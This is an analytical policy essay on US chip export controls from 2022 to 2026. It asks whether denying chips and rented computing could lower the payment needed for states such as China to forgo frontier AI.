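# Export controls as a substitute for paying states to forgo frontier AI

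## What a state gives up by forgoing frontier AI, and how denial changes the price

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Few countries can build it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. Some researchers think the most advanced systems could endanger everyone, and several of them have proposed that states promise not to build such systems, or to keep them within some limit. A state that makes this promise gives up a chance at something valuable and may ask for compensation.

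Export controls, which forbid the sale of particular goods abroad or require a license for it, might reduce the payment a state would need to forgo frontier AI. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, from China and a growing list of other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. A state that cannot get chips is less likely to succeed at building frontier AI, so it gives up less by promising not to try and might accept a smaller payment or none.

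### What restraint costs a state

Restraint, a state's commitment not to develop frontier AI, has an economic cost. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. Nobody knows whether that expectation is right, but the price of restraint depends on what governments expect.

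A state that forgoes frontier AI also gives up some independence. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, observes that a few rich countries and China do most AI development, which could leave other nations dependent on foreign systems with little influence over their development. A government worried about this may want its own frontier system even if a foreign one would serve its economy just as well. Money is poor compensation for this loss because, as the paper notes, a share of the profits from AI may do nothing for self-determination.

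Governments would also give up some freedom to change their minds. Finke expects governments' views of AI's risks and benefits to shift faster than their views on most other policies, and expects governments to prefer agreements with a plausible way out. With an exit clause, a state presumably gives up less by promising, but the promise is also worth less to whoever pays for it.

What a state gives up also depends on its frontier odds, the probability that it would develop its own frontier AI if left to itself. These odds must differ enormously between countries. Finke takes American models to be around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and most other states are much further behind. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A middle-sized country that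 promises not to build frontier AI may therefore be giving up something very valuable that it was very unlikely to get.

### Why outsiders reach for chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Data and algorithms are information, which is hard to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make chips different. Outsiders can detect large numbers of them, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold them, because they are physical objects. Officials can count them and measure their performance. A small number of firms dominate several steps of their supply chain.

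That concentration gives a handful of governments so much influence. The credit insurer Atradius names three firms on which AI hardware particularly depends: Nvidia in the United States for chip design, ASML in the Netherlands for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture. Epoch AI explains that leading AI chips also rely on TSMC for packaging, because they use its method of joining processors to memory. Lin writes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that the United States and its partners also control many lesser-known inputs.

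*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile usefully. Unlike uranium, they become outdated within months or years, so a developer has to keep buying them to stay at the frontier.

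The control point has weaknesses. Countries could eventually make their own chips, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns, and outsiders could then no longer restrict their supply. A state can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre. BIS extended the controls from shipped chips to rented computing only in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

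### Denial and paid restraint

Denial limits what a state can do by withholding chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing or models without its consent. Under paid restraint, a state chooses to hold back in exchange for money, technology, access or security guarantees.

Scholars of nuclear weapons drew this distinction between capability and choice half a century ago. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling called for a shift of emphasis away from "physical denial and technology secrecy" and towards states' incentives and expectations. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2011) quotes him and gives examples. North Korea, India and Pakistan acquired weapons technology despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Japan and Germany had the technical skill and chose not to use it.

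Proposals for AI often combine the two approaches. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit members' own AI development and apply export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment mainly to states outside the agreement. Belfield proposes something closer to a trade, in which only states that accept international safeguards and inspections could buy advanced chips.

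Clare and colleagues divide benefit-sharing, the practice of giving other states part of the gains from AI, into sharing development resources, access to finished systems, and money. Development resources such as computing power could help more countries build their own AI. Paying a state in chips, unlike paying it in cash, may therefore raise its odds of building frontier AI, and the price of its restraint depends on those odds.

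### The basic sum

The price of restraint is the least a state would accept to forgo frontier AI, and it depends on the state's frontier odds. Let *V* be the value to the state of succeeding, *p* its frontier odds and *C* the cost of trying, which it spends whether or not it succeeds. If failure and unpaid restraint are both worth zero, the programme is worth *pV* − *C* on average. A state that cares only about the average will refuse any offer below that amount, so *pV* − *C* is the price of restraint. Where *pV* is no greater than *C*, the programme is not worth running and the price is zero.

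Suppose *V* is 100 and *C* is 5. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for any state. The last column shows what happens if controls also double the cost of trying.

| Frontier odds (*p*) | Average gain before costs (*pV*) | Price of restraint if *C* = 5 | Price of restraint if *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

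Halving the programme's chance of success from 20% to 10% cuts the price of getting the state to forgo it by two-thirds, from 15 to 5, because the cost of trying stays the same. At 5% the programme only breaks even, so the state has no reason to run it and an outsider doesn't need to pay anything.

Controls may well raise *C* while lowering *p*, because a state under controls may have to pay smugglers or use more chips of lower quality. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) treats export controls and cloud access rules as tools that raise the cost of acquiring an AI capability, and so matter most to actors who are nearly indifferent about acquiring it. In the example, raising *C* from 5 to 10 ends the programme of a state with odds of 8%, but lowers the price only from 55 to 50 for a state with odds of 60%. Presumably China, whose models are some seven months behind the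 leader's, is much closer to the second case, and a country with no frontier developers is closer to the first. If so, denial most easily replaces payment for states that would have needed only a small payment.

Work on nuclear bargaining gives this calculation some support. In Benson and Wen's model, a government that wants weapons can build them at a fixed cost and always succeeds, which amounts to setting *p* at 100%. When the weapons are worth no more than they cost, there is an equilibrium in which nobody arms and the stronger power offers nothing. Once the government has armed, it accepts only an offer at least equal to the full value of keeping the weapons, because it has already spent the money. In the example, a state with a 20% chance of success would accept 15 to forgo the attempt before it began, but would want 20 to stop after spending its 5.

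The political scientists Bas and Coe also theorise that a deal has to be more generous when a nuclear programme seems close to success than when it is rudimentary. This matches the sum, in which the price rises with the odds of success. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a bomb is a finished object and the AI frontier keeps moving, so a state that reaches it may later fall behind.

A model built for AI suggests something similar. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers a leading state and a lagging one that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause together. A pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks, and moderate doubt about success widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. But this doubt is about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, and chip controls neither reduce nor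 increase it. The result therefore supports the general idea that worse prospects favour restraint, but it is weaker evidence that denial would have the same effect.

The sum is the least a state would accept, and a good bargainer could get much more. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, explains that an agreement not to build saves the resources that building would have consumed, and the two sides can split the saving. In his model, states for which building is neither too costly nor too dangerous receive concessions "commensurate with the value of the program". The most the other side would pay is what it expects to lose if the programme goes ahead. If that is less than the state's minimum, no payment will suit both.

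This calculation makes two simplifications that may be wrong. The first is that restraint is worth zero. A state that holds back could still buy AI services from abroad, or could find itself weaker as others advance. The second, which matters more for the argument about export controls, is that *V* stays fixed while denial changes *p* and *C*. A government that has just lost access to foreign chips may place a higher value on having its own frontier system. If *V* rises from 100 to 200 while the odds fall from 20% to 10%, the price is 15 again, so denial has not lowered it.

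### Delay, stopping and promises

Discussions of export controls often run together three different aims: delaying a rival, stopping its programme and obtaining a promise from it.

A delayed rival carries on and arrives later. In the example, a state whose odds over some period fall from 20% to 10% still has a programme worth running, so it will continue. Sytsma expects the same of export controls in general, which may delay rivals without containing them permanently.

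A programme stops when it is no longer worth its cost, for example when its odds of success are 5%. But a state that stops for this reason has made no promise to anyone, so it can restart as soon as chips become cheaper or a new supplier appears.

A promise requires the state's consent, and denying it chips does not by itself produce a promise. An agreement can also secure things that refusing to sell cannot. In Benson and Wen's model, for example, a state that takes the offer must accept outside verification as well as disarm. A state that stays out of frontier AI only because it cannot get chips has not let in any inspectors. Evidence that controls have slowed a rival also does not show that the rival would now sign an agreement, let alone sign one for little in return.

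### What the controls were for

American officials have mostly explained the controls in terms of military risk and technological lead. The October 2022 rules were meant to counter China's purchases of chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its military, according to a lawyers' note, Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Another lawyers' note, Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, describes the October 2023 revision as primarily an effort to preserve American leadership in AI.

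The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department announced in January 2025, would have capped chip sales to many countries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would keep the most advanced AI from "our foreign adversaries" while sharing the benefits with partners (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026 and replaced it with narrower controls. The new rule's stated purpose is to prevent certain foreign actors from using advanced computing power built on American technology "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

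None of these statements presents the controls as a way to make an agreement cheaper. The idea that denial can substitute for payment is an analyst's reading of the controls' effect, and it would be unfair to call them a failure for missing a goal they were never meant to meet. Belfield comes closest to making it an aim, arguing that tighter controls would preserve the option of later using the "chokehold on compute" to reinforce an international AI agency. That is an academic's proposal for what governments might do with the controls, and even under it the chips would eventually have to be sold to the states that agreed.

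## The chip, country and cloud controls of 2022 to 2026

A state that wants frontier AI can buy chips or make its own. It can also pay a foreign factory to make chips to its designs, rent time in another country's data centre, or obtain a finished model. The first American controls, in October 2022, covered only buying and making chips, and mainly concerned China. BIS later extended the controls to more countries and routes, but also loosened some of them.

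### Chips and chipmaking tools, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a license to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and some of the machines used to make them. The requirement covered many chips made outside the United States, because their makers used American technology, software or tools. BIS also restricted sales for supercomputers, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS could tighten controls on a company whose government stopped American officials from checking how it used the goods.

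The chip controls immediately made it harder for Chinese developers to train large models. The tool controls worked more slowly, by making it harder for Chinese factories to produce substitutes for the chips that developers could no longer buy.

The 2022 limits covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling chips in China that had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and, according to the Mondaq note on that revision, replaced it with a test of performance density, which is computing power relative to the chip's area. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the changes for chips, and its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) made those for chipmaking tools. Both took effect that November.

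BIS measures a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The main threshold in the rules is 4,800, less than a third of that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 also needs a license if its performance density is high enough, which presumably stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling more, smaller chips.

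The 2023 revision also extended the license requirement to more buyers. According to Mondaq's note, exporters now needed a license to export to 43 countries, a change meant to stop Chinese companies from routing chips through third countries. BIS also began to require a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Twenty-two countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the controls simply by setting up a subsidiary in an uncontrolled country.

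In December 2024 BIS targeted China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and extended controls to more chipmaking machines and chip-design software. It also put more than 140 organisations on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. Another lawyers' note, Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* (2024), explains that the new rules also widened BIS's authority over foreign-made goods. BIS normally has that authority only when at least 25% of a product's content is American, or 10% for sanctioned destinations, but any American content was now enough for certain tools used to make advanced chips.

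### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world. Its legal text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorts countries into three groups, usually called tiers. The top tier consists of the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS continued to presume that it would refuse licenses for the bottom tier, which consists of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Every other country is in the middle tier.

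BIS gave each middle-tier country an allowance of 790,000,000 TPP for chips installed there under license between 2025 and 2027. It would presume approval up to that limit and refuse applications beyond it. At 15,800 TPP per chip, the allowance equals 50,000 H100-class chips. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the same figure. The table converts the rule's main limits in the same way.

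| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer in one year, with no license | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| A middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | up to 100,000 |
| One approved operator in one middle-tier country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 |
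| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | about 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

A country could import more chips than its cap. BIS counted only licensed chips against the cap, and small orders needed no license if the buyer dealt directly with the exporter and stayed under the annual limit. Data-centre operators could also apply to become "validated end users". Each operator that passed a review by several government departments and met BIS's security requirements received its own allowance, separate from the country's, and more than one could work in the same country. By the end of 2025, a single approved operator could have had twice as many chips as everyone else in the country could obtain under ordinary licenses over three years.

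BIS meant these allowances to keep operators behind the frontier, and set them "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size of cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. Under its schedule, an operator could have about 40,000 H100-class chips in early 2025 and about 120,000 a year later. If the lag was exactly a year, an operator at its limit in early 2025 would have had a third of the chips in a frontier cluster.

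Operators from top-tier countries could apply for a broader approval, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. They could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A large cloud company could therefore put a great deal of hardware in a middle-tier country, but the host country would not own it.

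BIS tried to stop middle-tier developers from getting around the limits by renting computing power. Top-tier companies that bought chips without a license had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside that tier enough computing power to train the most advanced models. A middle-tier developer could still rent smaller amounts.

The last part of the rule covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. BIS required a license to export weights that a developer kept private if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It would refuse licenses by default for destinations outside the top tier, although companies based in the top tier could store weights in middle-tier countries under security conditions. The requirement also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Models with published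 weights were exempt, as were any models weaker than the best published one. BIS still let people use even the most advanced American models over the internet, which may reduce how much a state would have to be paid to forgo developing its own.

The rule has come closer than any other American control to deliberately limiting how likely states that the United States does not regard as adversaries are to build frontier AI. BIS wrote that the caps would let middle-tier companies "develop any AI models short of the frontier". A government could get its country's cap doubled by giving assurances that it would protect the chips, but BIS did not ask it to promise not to build frontier AI. The rule offered the extra chips in return for security, so they were not payment for forgoing frontier AI. American officials also had commercial aims. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength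 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, called for the world's AI to run "on American rails".

Giving every middle-tier country the same cap made little sense as a way to control the odds of a country building frontier AI. The law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *The Parting Blow* that India and the Solomon Islands would have had the same allowance. A cap of 50,000 chips might have held India back but would hardly have affected the Solomon Islands.

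### The decision not to enforce it

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. An update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, both of which took another 18 months.

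No middle-tier country has therefore been subject to the cap. Some companies may have changed their plans between January and May 2025, but there is no record of how three years of capped sales would have affected any state's chance of developing frontier AI or its willingness to sign an agreement.

The announcement also left exporters unsure which older controls still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten some of the 2023 provisions, including the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still held, as the lawyer Scott Wise explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the year before the guidance as an open door and reports that it is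 unclear how many chips went through. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration also changed its mind about which chips China itself could buy. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall below the October 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the chip there. In July it said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China.

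A larger concession followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, which has about the same computing power as an H100 but more memory. The next month, BIS changed its policy to judge applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then, its default had been to refuse them.

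The written conditions are strict. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and making them must not take factory capacity away from American customers. A third party must test each shipment in the United States before export. The chips would presumably incur a 25% import tariff when they enter the country for the test, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chinese importers must also vet their own customers. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that this includes cloud companies, which must keep blacklisted users from accessing the chips remotely.

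The 50% limit is a ratio, so the number of chips China may receive rises with American sales. If American customers bought 100,000 H200s, China could receive up to 50,000, as many H100-class chips as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. If they bought a million, China could receive up to 500,000. BIS may license far fewer, and Chinese companies may not buy all the chips it licenses. But China could in principle receive more of these chips than the previous administration had planned to allow countries that were not under an arms embargo.

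### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that they had been renting capacity from foreign data centres, including some in Southeast Asia. The older controls largely missed this because the chips never entered China and did not belong to a Chinese company.

BIS released a rule to close the gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, when BIS formally published it. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement for a rule issued by BIS.

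Under the central provision, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100-class chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of 750. Either figure is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single middle-tier buyer import each year without a license.

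The threshold is also far below the scale of frontier training. BIS's schedule from January 2025 put a cluster one generation behind the frontier at about 270,000 H100-class chips by the end of 2026, more than 350 times the threshold. A Chinese developer could not reach that size by renting 760 chips at each of several hundred sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads or computing resources. If the rule works as written, it bars renting a frontier-scale cluster without a license but still allows fairly substantial smaller projects.

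Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- BIS presumes that an exporter knows about a prohibited use if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers and their owners.
- A data centre may need a license for chips it already has if it begins serving a restricted company with them. Centres that were already providing such services had 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.
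- Holland & Knight notes that the control also covers an intermediary from an unrestricted country that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplies one with a model.

The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, but not systems that generate new content. BIS will judge license applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

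BIS also argued that the older rule, which requires a license to send chips "for" a Chinese company, had always applied when such a company was the main remote user of a data centre. It advised exporters who had read the requirement more narrowly to report themselves. If BIS is right, some of the large rental deals made before November 2026 were already illegal without a license.

A second provision covers countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the transfer of legally sold chips to forbidden buyers. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. In reviewing applications, BIS considers how well the country's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement. Holland & Knight's summary also lists a license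 requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only approved entities. American officials may also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

Companies based in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries do not need the license for the five countries. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report identifying the parties, the destination, the product, and its quantity and computing power. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian company generally needs one. The exemption probably makes diversion easier to monitor, but a host country may own few of the chips on its territory as a result.

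The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design an AI chip and have it made abroad under a misleading description. Under an earlier presumption, certain advanced chips count as controlled data-centre chips unless the factory can show otherwise. National Law Review explains that BIS has removed two of the ways factories could do this when the chip's designer comes from a restricted country or one of the five newly licensed ones. In those cases, BIS must generally have approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight adds that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorised", so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

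When BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it removed the country tiers, the middle-tier caps, the special approvals for data centres, the exception for small orders and the control on model weights. It kept its authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including chips already built into servers.

Rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule changed which countries the controls restrict. The rule would have limited how much computing power India or Brazil could acquire for its own purposes. The new rule sets no limit on either country's total. Brazilian buyers need licenses because BIS worries about chips reaching companies from China and other embargoed countries, not because Brazil might build frontier AI. India is not among the five. Any claim that current American controls make restraint cheaper to buy therefore has to rest mainly on their effect on China and the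 other embargoed countries. Even for China the policy is mixed, since BIS has opened a way to buy H200s directly while closing off large-scale renting.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would write such controls into law. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. It could prevent a repeat of the H200 decision, which the administration made on its own authority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026.

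The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, so that a seller could learn if chips sold to one country had been diverted to another. The Match Act concerns chipmaking tools, many of which come from companies outside the United States. It would press allied governments to bring their controls into line with American ones.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the main export-control statute to remote access. BIS's November rule regulates rented computing indirectly, through licenses for the chips in the data centre. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself, including access to chips installed before any rule applied to them.

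## The case for denial first

Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, urged the Senate to pass all four of these bills and two more. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, wants to use the bills to preserve America's advantage in computing power. In his testimony, he doesn't ask China to agree to anything.

Other advocates of denial do aim for an agreement, so the case comes in two versions. In the first, controls secure a lead that makes a bargain with China unnecessary, or lets the United States and its allies set the rules without one. In the second, controls worsen China's prospects outside an agreement, so that it negotiates and accepts less. Advocates of both versions recommend much the same controls today, but they disagree about what the United States should eventually do with them.

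### A lead instead of a bargain

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the first version at length. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, thinks Chinese developers have talent, energy and data but too few chips. In its account, they stay close to the frontier by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close these routes. A capability that American companies reach in 2028 would then arrive in China in 2029 or 2030.

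Anthropic expects such a lead to grow. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more efficient methods, and the advantage increases as AI systems do more of the research themselves. The company also thinks a large lead would be safer. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A developer two years ahead could be more cautious, although nothing would oblige it to use the time that way.

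Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, made a similar case to the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He said the main question for American policy was how to keep China behind "for as long as possible". He particularly emphasized chipmaking tools, because China might stockpile or smuggle finished chips but needs a full set of tools to keep producing its own.

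*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, describes a more modest aim for the controls, which is to delay and degrade China's frontier AI. They can do this even if some chips get through. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches without warranties, while a developer training a large model needs a steady supply of matching hardware. This may understate the leakage, since Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

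All of this describes a delay, so the lead can replace a bargain only if it keeps growing or if the leader uses the time to gain some lasting protection. Anthropic suggests this protection could come from better cyber defences, worldwide use of American AI, and a larger coalition writing the rules. No one knows how well these would work once China caught up.

The physicist Max Tegmark raises a more basic objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, a country gains little by building them first, and a lead over China reduces that danger only if the leading country is willing to hold back.

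### A weaker rival and a cheaper bargain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an early form of the second version in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would secure its own AI supply chain and block authoritarian states' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The essay calls military superiority "the stick" and a share of AI's benefits "the carrot", in a passage quoted by *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay. The coalition would offer the benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until even its adversaries would do better to stop competing and take the benefits.

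This is close to paid restraint, with denial bringing down the price. An offer that China would once have refused might then be enough.

Amodei has since changed the offer but kept the controls. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking tools freely and deny them to adversaries. Less like-minded countries could join by meeting its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Members would not have to forgo frontier AI, and the shared chips would help them build it. The coalition would reward political alignment instead. China's government might find the condition on repression harder to accept than a limit on AI.

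By September 2026, Amodei wanted everyone to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep pace. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But in the same essay he asked Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on its use of data centres abroad, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

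The September essay keeps denial but changes what China is supposed to give up. Adversaries were to abandon the competition in return for benefits in the 2024 proposal, whereas in 2026 Amodei proposes that both sides slow down without halting. That asks less of China than abandoning the competition and should cost less, except that China would be slowing down while behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

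Anthropic's paper also contains this second argument. It calls a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states, and argues that a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. It does not specify the terms.

The two versions differ on what the United States should do if China is willing to sign. Under the first, it should keep tightening controls anyway. Under the second, it has to offer China something in return, such as looser controls, money or access to finished models. FDD opposes loosening the controls because it expects Beijing to "pocket" any relaxation, stockpile the chips and keep replacing them with its own. Chhabra calls control of chipmaking tools "leverage" but doesn't say what he would trade it for. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to promise anything to get them lifted.

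### Why begin with denial

Denial can begin without China's consent, which a treaty would need. BIS put its November 2026 rule into effect three days after releasing it. But the United States does need its allies to cooperate. Feith says Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China tools, components and servicing that American controls are meant to keep from it. Persuading allies is presumably easier than persuading China, but it has taken years.

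Speed matters more if AI is advancing quickly. Anthropic warns that the chance to secure a large lead may not last, and Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act. A chip withheld from China this year can't be used to train a model there this year, even if negotiations are slow. But controls introduced in stages give the target time to prepare. Chhabra says the Biden administration's agreements with allies on chipmaking tools came too late to stop China from stockpiling.

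Denial also avoids rewarding states for starting programmes. In the earlier example, raising the odds from 10% to 20% raises the price of restraint by 10. A state that could double its odds for less than that would profit by expanding its programme before negotiating, even if it never meant to finish, and other states would notice. Withholding chips creates no such incentive, although it may give states other reasons to want their own supply.

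Finally, denial can work on a state that would break a promise. Chhabra thinks Beijing wants a deal in which America supplies advanced technology and China licenses exports of raw materials such as rare earths. He expects even this deal to last only until China could make the technology itself. If he is right, money spent on a Chinese promise would buy very little. Withholding chips limits China's capabilities regardless of its intentions, and inspectors would have to track the chips but not enter Chinese laboratories.

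The point is stronger for terrorists and other groups with which no government could make an agreement. The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping dangerous AI capabilities from such rogue actors. To restrain great powers, the paper relies instead on the threat that each would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate AI. It therefore strongly supports denying chips to rogue actors, but gives much less support to the idea that denial could make China's restraint cheaper.

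### Claims that evidence can test

Denial by definition needs no consent from its target, but much of the rest of the case depends on facts about chips, China and bargaining. Amodei made one of the clearest predictions in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy. He said that whether Chinese companies keep making near-frontier models depends on how many chips they can get.

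| Claim | Who makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers need many more advanced chips to stay near the frontier | Amodei, in ChinaTalk | They keep up while their share of the world's computing power falls |
| China cannot soon replace the chips and tools it is denied | Anthropic, Feith, FDD | Chinese factories make competitive chips in large numbers |
| A lead in computing power grows into a lasting lead in AI | Anthropic | The gap between models narrows while the gap in chips widens |
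| Better enforcement can close the main leaks | Anthropic | Smuggling and foreign rental continue on a large scale despite tighter rules |
| A large American lead makes China readier to cooperate | Anthropic | China refuses to negotiate, or values its own AI more highly |

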